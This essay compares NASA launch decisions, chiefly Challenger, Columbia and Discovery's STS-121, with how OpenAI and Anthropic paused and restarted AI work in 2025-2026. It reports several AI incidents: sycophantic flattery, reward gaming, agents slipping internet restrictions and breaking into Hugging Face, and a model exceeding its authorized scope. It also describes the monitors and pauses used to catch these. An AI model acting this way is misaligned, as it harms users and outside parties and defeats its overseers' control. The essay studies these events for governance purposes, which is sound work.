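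Laboratory leaders may be better than other forecasters at predicting AI progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel has often underestimated progress, so the leaders could turn out to be closer to the truth. That would be a reason to listen to them about what the next training run will produce, but it wouldn't show that they can predict what people will do with the result. They also have products to sell and investors to impress.

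Outside forecasters don't solve the problem either. Superforecasters did better than virologists on the laboratory trial but worse than domain experts on AI progress. Combining people's forecasts helps more than choosing among them. In the 2022 comparison, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. Kahneman and Klein add that simple formulas often beat human judgment where cues are weak, because a formula is consistent. But a formula needs similar past cases and fairly stable conditions, and AI launches have neither.

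Evaluators can still contribute a good deal without forecasting. Someone who can't say whether a harm has a 1 percent or a 5 percent chance may be the only person in the room who knows it could happen. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. People think of more criticisms when they take the failure as certain.

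### A record that would settle it

If evaluators and executives wrote down forecasts before each launch, comparing them would help show whether the evaluators know enough to be deferred to, but only with enough forecasts. Suppose that serious jailbreaks and similar events happen 20 percent of the time, and that evaluators always forecast 20 percent while executives always forecast 10 percent. A standard score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The evaluators would need about 250 independent questions before their lead was twice its standard error. A company with six launches a year would have to ask more than forty questions at each one to reach that number in a year. It would probably need even more, because one bad jailbreak could decide several questions at once, so they wouldn't be independent.

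The company should also score outside forecasters and a simple rule, such as assuming that this launch will go like the last one. If the evaluators beat the executives but not the rule, they have little claim to authority on forecasts, though they may still deserve it on what the tests found. The company should keep the forecasts for models it holds back, too. Nobody will see how those models would have behaved in public, so a record of released models alone leaves out the cases the evaluators worried about most. A limited release to a few hundred users would show some of that behavior.

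Even a good record would cover only common harms. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in the 2022 comparison, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term catastrophe. An executive therefore can't learn much about whom to believe on epidemics by looking at who forecasts jailbreaks well.

Trials like Active Site's could fill part of the gap, because they measure a step toward harm and produce results in months. A developer could run one for each major model and have its evaluators and executives predict the result beforehand. Forecasters seem to learn from such results. After seeing Active Site's, most of those surveyed lowered their expectations of language models in a repeat trial, and their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved closer together.

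## What spaceflight launch decisions show

NASA has a long record of launches to learn from, which AI developers lack. It approves each flight in reviews that take weeks, and mission control handles problems during the flight, so one organization makes both planned and operational decisions. After its accidents, investigators publicly questioned the people involved, so much is known about who objected and who overruled them. The record leans towards disasters because launches that managers delayed out of caution aren't investigated.

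### The night before Challenger

By mid-January 1986, NASA had completed its planned process for deciding whether to launch the shuttle Challenger. Contractors had certified in writing the parts they had built, managers at NASA's centres had endorsed the certificates, and Jesse Moore, the official in charge of spaceflight, had chaired the final review on 15 January. None of the paperwork mentioned trouble with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the two booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, found that NASA had imposed a launch restriction because of this damage. The booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and Moore did not know.

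On 27 January NASA called off the day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning, when the forecast was for 26°F at launch time. At about 2:30 p.m. Utah time on the 27th, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, met to discuss the cold. They feared that a cold O-ring would be slow to seal its joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared sealing the joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

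Thiokol put its case to NASA that evening in a telephone conference that began at 8:45 and involved 34 people in three places, by Diane Vaughan's count in *NASA Cultures*. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, the manager who signed Thiokol's readiness papers, said he therefore could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not go against it. In practice, then, Thiokol had vetoed the launch at that point.

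Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said that with a minimum of 53°F, the shuttle might not fly until April. He had a point, because the engineers wanted to postpone one flight, but their rule would have applied to every later launch in cold weather.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the company took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers then made the decision among themselves.

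At about eleven Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

So NASA and Thiokol remade in under nine hours a decision that had taken them weeks. Decisions on a flight deck have to be fast because the aircraft will run out of fuel, but here the time pressure came from the schedule. The shuttle could have stayed on the pad for another day or another week. The managers spent most of the evening consulting the engineers, who lost the argument even though everyone had heard them.

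### Who had to prove what

The engineers lost the argument partly because the burden of proof had reversed. In an ordinary readiness review, a contractor has to show that its hardware is fit to fly. Lund told the Commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the switch only days later. Boisjoly could not prove it, because when NASA officials asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. Someone also pointed out that soot had leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F.

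Thiokol and NASA already had better evidence. The Commission later listed the temperatures of all the earlier flights, including those without O-ring damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300. One more day would probably have been enough for somebody to put these figures in a table. Hardy and Mulloy would then have had evidence they could check instead of an engineer's conviction, though it concerned damage and could not show that a joint would fail.

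The officials with the authority to launch knew none of this. Moore, the program manager Arnold Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objection. Mulloy had spoken to Aldrich by telephone around midnight, but only about the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy thought that the O-ring issue belonged at his own level and that he had resolved it. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. That is plausible, though the officials gave their assurances after seven people had died.

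The case gives some support to three of the four positions. Thomas testified that NASA would not have flown if the launch criteria had included a 53°F minimum, which favours a pre-set rule. Such rules can also miss warning signs: on the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting the pad for ice measured about 8°F on part of one booster and did not report it because no criterion covered surface temperature.

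The case for a veto is weaker than it looks, because Thiokol had one and withdrew it. Its engineers could advise their managers, who spoke for the company, and NASA was a major customer. Mason recalled that during Thiokol's half-hour off the call with NASA, a test came up in which an O-ring still sealed after technicians had cut large pieces out of it. But no one had to show NASA why that test answered the concern about cold.

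Boisjoly testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. He complained that the managers had made him prove that the launch was unsafe.

### Misconduct or mistake

The Commission blamed the decision process and the managers who ran it. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its own engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer." Mulloy denied that anyone had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him.

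Vaughan, a sociologist, at first thought the case was an example of organizational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she found in the thirteenth month of her research that this was wrong. She had picked the three most controversial apparent rule violations for close study and discovered that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. After working through an archive of more than 122,000 pages, she concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct".

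Vaughan's explanation starts years before the telephone conference. The shuttle's design did not allow hot gas to erode the O-rings, but this happened as early as the second flight. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the joint could withstand more, and accepted it, which set a precedent for the next flight. Sometimes a flight without damage came next, so the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Later, damage occurred so often that it seemed normal. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She adds that budget decisions in the White House and Congress had pushed NASA to run the shuttle like a business, and that the Commission left these decisions out of its findings.

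The two accounts have different implications for who should decide. If managers overrode good advice, a veto for the engineers would have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, the engineers had helped make the damage acceptable, and deferring to them at most of the earlier reviews would have changed nothing. Boisjoly's testimony partly supports her account. He said he had been comfortable continuing to fly under normal conditions because tests showed that the O-ring kept contact in the first moments after ignition. But he and others at Thiokol had been worried for months, and had been trying since October to get data on how cold affected the rubber.

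On the last night, at least, the engineers were right under either account. In her chapter in *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan writes that "deference to engineering expertise was missing" both at this conference and during Columbia's flight. She thinks the situation was new enough that people could have improvised, but they followed the routine of a formal review, in which engineers came second. Her evidence most strongly supports deference during the few hours when the plan had run into something unexpected.

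### Sixteen days with Columbia

Columbia's managers had more time. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.67 pounds broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, and videos of it circulated widely inside NASA. The shuttle was not due back until 1 February.

Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team wanted satellite images of Columbia's wing, but managers turned down the attempts to get them, partly because the engineers had not gone through the proper channel. According to Vaughan, another reason was that turning the shuttle to face a camera would have lengthened the mission and put a later launch at risk. The managers wanted the engineers to show that they needed the images, which was hard to do without having them. The engineers had a damage estimate from a computer model called Crater,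 but the Boeing engineers who used the model did not know its limits. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot air got in through a hole in the wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven crew members.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this team had a "fuzzy" charter and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. It called that lack of connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication. The managers relied on what Vaughan calls an informal chain of command, in which one influential person's opinion counted for more than data.

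This decision fell between an operational one and a planned one. An anomaly prompted it, as on a flight deck, but people had days to consult each other. The extra time did not help because the managers did not use it to find out more. The Board later judged that if NASA had discovered the hole within about the first week, it might have been able to send the shuttle Atlantis to fetch the crew.

Columbia gives the best support in NASA's history for deferring to experts, though only for giving them a modest kind of authority. The engineers needed the power to order a photograph of the shuttle, not to decide how it came home. A veto over launches would not have helped, since the shuttle was already in orbit. The usual objection about values has little force here, because a manager can settle in advance how much delay an engineer may cause to collect evidence. An AI developer could face much the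 same choice when an evaluator notices something odd in a model that thousands of people are already using and asks for time and computing power to investigate.

### Technical authority and recorded dissent

After Challenger, NASA tried to strengthen its safety staff by creating a safety office at headquarters, but the safety offices at its centres still got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any flight. The Columbia Board thought this solution imperfect, but it wanted an independent body with the authority to halt launch preparations and to step in after launch when an anomaly occurred, which is what Columbia's engineers had lacked.

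The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority to put specialists in control of technical requirements and waivers. The authority would also independently check launch readiness and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA Headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

Aldrich's testimony about Challenger shows why the Board cared about who decides what counts as an anomaly. Marshall's booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's office from one flight to the next.

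NASA adopted a weaker version. It had engineering and safety officials report to their own superiors outside the programs, and it wrote down a procedure for dissent. Under the current rules, the two sides in a dispute document the facts they agree on and their positions, and the question goes up a level. It can reach the Administrator, who heads the agency. A dissenter can force someone more senior to decide, but cannot stop a launch alone.

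### Two no-go votes on Discovery

In June 2006 NASA's two top technical officials used this kind of dissent against the launch of the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121, planned for 1 July. On Discovery's previous flight, the first after the Columbia accident, a one-pound piece of foam had come off the external tank. NASA had since removed the part it came from, but 37 smaller pieces of foam, called ice-frost ramps, still covered the brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that a piece of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst place, do catastrophic damage. NASA had tested a new ramp design in a wind tunnel, but a large chunk of it blew off, while the old design shed very little, Spaceflight Now reported.

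The engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning they expected the ramps to destroy a shuttle over about a hundred flights. No shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). Officials at the readiness review took the following positions.

| Official | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Scolese, chief engineer | No-go, but would not appeal | NASA might lose the vehicle. The crew could shelter on the space station |
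| Bryan O'Connor, chief of safety | No-go, but would not appeal | The risk was too high for the program to accept, though the Administrator could accept it |
| Wayne Hale, shuttle program manager | Go, for a few flights | The risk was too high for him to take alone, so he passed it up |
| Michael Griffin, Administrator | Go | The flight record was reassuring, the crew could shelter, and NASA had to finish the station by 2010 |

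Scolese and O'Connor each crossed out the printed words of agreement on the launch certificate and wrote in their own. Scolese's text begins "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (NASASpaceflight, 2006) reports that a propulsion engineering group also called the risk unacceptable and warned that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program."

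Griffin, an engineer himself, gave his reasons at a press conference transcribed in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He disputed the word "probable". The ramps had never destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights, and the models predicted more trouble than the flights had shown. He took the mismatch as a sign that NASA did not understand the foam well enough, and thought it had to fly to learn more. If the foam did damage the shuttle, the crew could wait on the station for a rescue. He openly accepted the risk that another major accident would end the program, because the money for shuttles would stop in 2010. Asked how he had tried to sway the objectors, he said that "Advisors advise" and that he had not tried to change their minds.

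This comes very close to Cohen's unequal dialogue. The review took two full days in front of about 250 people, and the specialists spoke bluntly. Then the accountable decision-maker overruled them and explained himself in public. A sceptic would point out that the 2010 deadline was the kind of schedule pressure Vaughan blames for both accidents. The Los Angeles Times called it unprecedented for NASA to launch after both offices had found the risk unacceptable. Unlike in 1986, the man in charge had heard the objection. The two dissenters agreed in a joint statement from NASA (2006) that the agency was taking the risk "with its eyes wide open."

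The two votes also show how the power of a vote affects the way people use it. O'Connor said he voted no-go to make sure the decision went to the highest level, and that he felt no need to "lie down in the flame trench". He was free to vote no-go because his vote did not stop the flight. If it had been a veto, he might well have voted go on a risk he thought was only slightly above what was acceptable.

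The plan to shelter the crew had a weakness because the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor admitted that sending it would be a hard decision.

### Why a safe flight settles little

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July. The safe landing is almost no evidence of whether Griffin was right. Suppose "probable" meant an even chance of losing a shuttle over a hundred flights. The chance of loss on each flight would then be about 0.7 percent, so Discovery would have had about a 99.3 percent chance of landing safely even if the engineers were correct.

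Griffin's evidence has a milder form of the same problem. At a risk of 0.7 percent per flight, the chance of 114 flights without such a loss is about 45 percent, so his record is consistent with the engineers' rating. Over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned, the same risk would add up to about an 11 percent chance of losing a shuttle. Whether finishing the station was worth that risk is a question of value that safe landings could not settle.

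In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. Helium leaked on the way, and several thrusters failed as it approached. NASA and Boeing spent more than two months on tests. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the astronauts back, but NASA officials thought they could not predict the thrusters' behaviour well enough. On 24 August Bill Nelson, then NASA's Administrator, announced that Starliner would return without the astronauts. He mentioned both shuttle accidents in explaining why.

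Boeing's capsule landed safely in September, as the company's engineers had said it could, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. The safe landing doesn't make NASA's decision a mistake, just as Discovery's safe landing doesn't make Griffin's decision correct.

The Starliner decision also followed the usual burden of proof. The contractor had to show that the capsule was safe, and doubt counted against flying a crew in it, whereas in 1986 doubt had counted in favour of launching. NASA could be strict in 2024 because it had another way to bring the astronauts down and they could wait on the station. An AI company that already has a good model on the market is in a similar position, since its customers can keep using that model while it holds back the next one.

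### How far the comparison reaches

A shuttle launch is a single event with a known crew and date, whereas millions of people may use a released AI model for purposes that nobody reviewed. Some of them will try to get around its safeguards, and they will adapt to the developer's tests. The cold weather that concerned Thiokol's engineers was a hazard that did not change in response to testing. Challenger also broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, which made it clear that the decision to launch had been wrong, and AI developers seldom get feedback that fast or clear.

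Spaceflight also differs from AI release in who bears the risk. After Challenger, NASA brought astronauts into its management and had one sign the final approval to launch. Discovery's crew knew about the foam and could have declined to fly, but most of the people whom a released model might harm have no such choice.

Griffin also had a better claim to accept a risk than a chief executive has. A president had nominated him and the Senate had confirmed him, so he answered indirectly to the public, and he was risking a government vehicle. This gave him something like what Feaver calls the right to be wrong. A chief executive would not gain that right by copying Griffin's procedure.

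A training run resembles a shuttle launch more than a model release does, because one team starts it on a chosen day. But engineers can stop a training run partway through, which nobody could do with a shuttle's booster rockets once they were burning. Griffin also had no equivalent of a limited release, because NASA could not see how the foam behaved in flight without launching a whole shuttle.

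## Can AI developers keep the two kinds of decision apart?

At NASA, people usually know whether they are making a planned decision or an operational one, because lift-off separates the two. AI developers have no comparable dividing point, because staff test a model, use it inside the company and keep changing it after release, and something can go wrong at any stage. A decision about a repair can then become a decision about whether to continue training.

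OpenAI and Anthropic have described several such moments since 2025. Most of the evidence comes from their own accounts, written afterward, and both companies had a strong incentive to present events favorably.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the experienced designers who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they were mostly thinking about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem at that stage.

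OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch. A week later it described that decision as "the wrong call."

The testers had no evidence to show for their unease, which was the sort of knowledge that Jensen and Meckling say is hard to pass on, whereas the user trial produced numbers that any executive could read. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm by malicious users. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

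Still, a tester's unease doesn't necessarily justify cancelling an update. Suppose that testers feel something is off before 80 percent of bad updates and 30 percent of good ones, and that one update in ten is bad. An update that made testers uneasy would then have a 23 percent chance of being bad, and if OpenAI cancelled every such update, it would lose more than three good ones for each bad one it stopped. But a 23 percent chance is high enough to justify examining the update for longer if doing so takes little time or money.

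OpenAI withdrew the model much faster than it had launched it. It monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They had far less to consider than before the launch, because the old version was ready and they knew how it behaved.

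Restoring the earlier model couldn't undo the conversations people had already had with the sycophantic one. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them may have spent four or five days taking its advice.

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. The promise gives the testers' warnings more weight but gives the testers no authority. OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a warning was serious enough, so a similar warning could lead to the same argument.

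### Stopping and restarting at OpenAI

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work alone on a problem for very long periods. The model did things that its users had not permitted and that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the old tasks with the new safeguards on. These caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, staff judged the ones that got through to be minor, and OpenAI restored limited access.

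OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents this episode as an argument for starting small, and the argument is fairly good. The company made a planned decision to deploy, an operational decision to stop, and a planned decision to restart based on new evidence. But the pause didn't undo everything. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew a result the model had posted on a public website, other people had already seen it and built on it.

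OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day its investigators found evidence that its agents had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

Before the attack, OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations restarted, apparently without a planned decision. In late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 5 July other staff, who were recovering a crashed internal service, noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the service within hours, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents were on the internet again. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant the May observations were.

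On 5 July, staff close to the problem fixed it quickly and without deferring to rank, much as HRO research recommends, but the people with the relevant knowledge were in another team. The staff who did the repair saw the problem as a broken service, and there is no sign that anyone considered the separate question of whether to let those models run again.

When OpenAI did recognize the problem, it stopped the evaluation quickly but took longer to stop the model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates:

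- **17 July:** OpenAI, having read Hugging Face's public report of a break-in, contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19 July:** An automated security alert reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the evaluation.
- **20 July:** Investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face, and OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running at all.
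- **23 July:** Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible, and of models derived from it.
- **29 July:** Staff shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which they had missed.

The stop took ten days to complete, too late to keep the agents out of Hugging Face's systems, which they had entered on 11 July. OpenAI has since been building tools to halt evaluations across the company by task type or model.

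OpenAI also made larger choices. Straight after the attack, it paused all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then restored them one by one. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that other research and work on customer products continued. By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because on 7 August it had said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.

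On 26 August OpenAI wrote that the largest run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. It restarted the run on 28 August, 40 days after the alert, while holding back some smaller experimental runs. It said that the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say which result from the smaller runs had been convincing, or who had been convinced. By then the decision had all the features of a planned one. The company had weeks to decide, several teams held parts of the evidence, and waiting delayed the schedule but made nothing else worse.

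OpenAI also wrote a rule for future anomalies. It aims for its monitors to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams are therefore meant to stop when in doubt, as a sailor on a flight deck is. But up to an hour can pass before they do, which is about how long OpenAI's long-running model took to find a way around its restrictions earlier in the year. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

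### September: one fast stop and two slower choices

On 20 September, 23 days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI again had to stop a training run after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It is not clear whether this was the run that had restarted in August. Someone who thinks the August restart was hasty could point out that the safeguards failed within weeks. OpenAI could reply that it noticed this failure and stopped the run, whereas the July intrusion went on for days.

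Stopping one run was an operational decision. By 25 September the company had paused training, evaluation and use with tools for all its most capable models. This wider pause is hard to classify. It began with an anomaly and was decided within five days, but it affected the whole research program, and no engineer watching a single run could have known whether it was worth the disruption. Accounts of the reason also differ. The Press Trust of India tied the pause to the run on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

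The third decision was to shelve a launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The company shelved it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This looks like an ordinary planned decision in which executives judged test results, but it became public only days after the wider pause and may not have been independent of it. Executives who have just stopped most of their advanced training probably interpret a worrying test result differently from executives who are on schedule.

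The release was the easiest of the three to reconsider, because OpenAI still had the model. The wider pause was also reversible, but each day was expensive, and pressure to end it would grow the longer it lasted.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It published its call for safety cases in training three days after the pause became known. OpenAI does not seem to have announced when the pause ended. In mid-November METR was to examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that large-scale training had resumed, although that run could have been an earlier one.

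### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure of an incident led Anthropic to start reviewing records of its own evaluations two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got into real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Casar's office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's replies suggested its own systems would ever have caught the cases. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing.

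Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, lists what it stopped and what it had restarted:

| What Anthropic paused | How long | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Not stated | Running again, under new rules for partners |
| Its own cyber evaluations | "Briefly" | Running again, with a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment |
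| Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning running again. Some environments waiting for a manual review, others for a better classifier |

Nolan (2026) described this in Fortune as a pause in training unreleased models. Anthropic described a narrower pause, which covered the riskier environments but not every run.

A developer uses evaluations to find out what a model can do before deciding whether to release it. A company that halts its evaluations to prevent one kind of harm must therefore either postpone its launches or decide on less evidence. Anthropic did not say whether the halt delayed any launch decision.

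Its account also includes a planned pause from before any of these incidents came to light. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and some had flaws that rewarded cheating. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It required each repaired environment to pass a new review before any training run could use it.

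The same month, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work. Of the decisions here, this one comes closest to giving specialists authority over a slow strategic choice. It is also the only one for which the company reports setting conditions for ending it. Somebody above the security team presumably agreed to the effort, but Anthropic doesn't mention it.

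Anthropic reports one case in which local judgment failed. Its automated monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, but the human reviewers, who were closest to the problem, dismissed the flags as false positives. Deferring to them kept the environments in use longer than they should have been. OpenAI's paged teams could make the same mistake, since they also have to judge whether an alarm is false, and they have less time to do it while expensive work is stopped.

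### Making a large decision smaller

Both companies rely on the idea that a developer can split one dangerous choice into several smaller ones. The developer can release a model to a few hundred people before releasing it to millions. During training, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint if the model starts to learn something bad.

Anthropic did this in February 2026. Partway through the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was gaming its rewards. For example, it wrote notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. They went back to a checkpoint from before it had learned to do so, changed the environments, and resumed, losing three days of training.

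A checkpoint is useful only if someone notices the problem soon. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a similar tendency, and Anthropic did not detect it until late in training. At OpenAI, the behaviour behind the July attack had grown more common over a training run, but the company discovered this only when it looked back. It locked the whole model away. Each checkpoint is also another copy to control, and the copy that OpenAI's staff missed until 29 July was a checkpoint.

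Staged release has a different limit, because a small trial is good at finding common faults but nearly useless for finding rare ones, which may include the worst. Suppose a developer first offers a model to 10,000 people for a week. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 each week has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in the trial. A fault that affects one user in a million each week has only a 1 percent chance of appearing, but after a full release to 500 million people it would affect about 500 of them every week.

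GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users was common enough for a small trial to reveal. OpenAI ran one, but it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. In 2026, Anthropic's auditing before release similarly gave no warning of how seriously its models could misbehave. Anthropic has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured task with no legitimate solution.

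When stages do work, they make a launch more like decisions on a flight deck, because each step is smaller, feedback comes sooner, and the company can go back. Evaluators can also make a prediction at every stage and soon see how it turned out, which gives them more of the practice that Kahneman and Klein say expertise depends on. This strengthens the case for letting evaluators decide whether to move to the next stage.

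When a launch proceeds in stages, the risk is that nobody decides on it as a whole. Each step looks minor next to the one before, and a fault that everyone accepted at 10,000 users will seem familiar at a million. Vaughan found something like this in the shuttle program, where each flight with damaged seals made the next one easier to approve. A developer could guard against this by choosing in advance a stage at which the decision goes back to the accountable decision-maker, whatever the earlier stages have shown.

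Some steps can't be taken in stages, because nobody can recall published weights or a result that other people have copied. Staged release also offers no protection against a model that stays inside the company. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it was being tested without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models.

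### How an incident forces a larger choice

The events of July and September suggest that a live incident can push a company into a strategic decision within days. OpenAI went from a security alert to a halt on much of its advanced research in less than a week, and did something similar in September. Eight days after the GPT-4o update began, it changed its policy on what could block a launch.

But neither the May warning nor the incident of 5 July forced a strategic decision, though both involved the same kind of behaviour that alarmed the company two weeks later. By then there was a victim outside the company, and Hugging Face had already told the public about it. Anthropic acted after a competitor's disclosure, not because of an alarm of its own. Going by these cases, an incident forces a strategic decision when outsiders know about it or soon will. Since companies rarely publish incidents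 they handled quietly, many may have led to no larger decision.

An incident also forces only the decision to stop, which needs little justification because a company can reverse it. The harder decision, when to restart and with what safeguards, can nearly always wait. OpenAI took 40 days over it in August, but in early July it seems not to have treated restarting as a decision at all. A developer could keep the two kinds of decision apart by letting whoever is on call stop a run but sending every restart after a serious alarm through a slower review. Staff would need a way to tell a serious alarm from a broken server, which was the difficulty on 5 July.

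### Who had the authority

The companies describe what they noticed and did in some detail, as the following table shows, but almost never say who made the choice.

| Decision | What raised the concern | Time to decide | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users' reactions | A day or so | Conversations people had already had |
| OpenAI pauses its long-running model, 2026 | Monitoring of limited internal use | Not stated | A result the model had made public |
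| OpenAI stops the evaluation, 19 July 2026 | An automated alert | Hours | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI widens its pause, September 2026 | Accounts differ | Up to five days | Contact with outside systems |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests | Not stated | Little, apart from lost time |
| Anthropic returns to a checkpoint, February 2026 | Odd notes in the model's work | Not stated | Three days of training |
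| Anthropic pauses evaluations and training environments, summer 2026 | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Not stated | Access to real systems, in one case months earlier |

These accounts usually attribute actions to "we" or to the company by name. OpenAI says that teams reported regularly to executives, and OpenAI (2026) adds that the company briefed the board's safety committee on the new controls and their effects, but neither statement identifies who gave the order. OpenAI's written policy gives its leaders the final decision on safeguards for models at defined levels of danger, but that rule doesn't settle who may order a stop on a Sunday night. Anthropic's post on its pauses doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Officer.

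Outside investigators have not filled the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning in May, the repair on 5 July and every decision to pause or restart.

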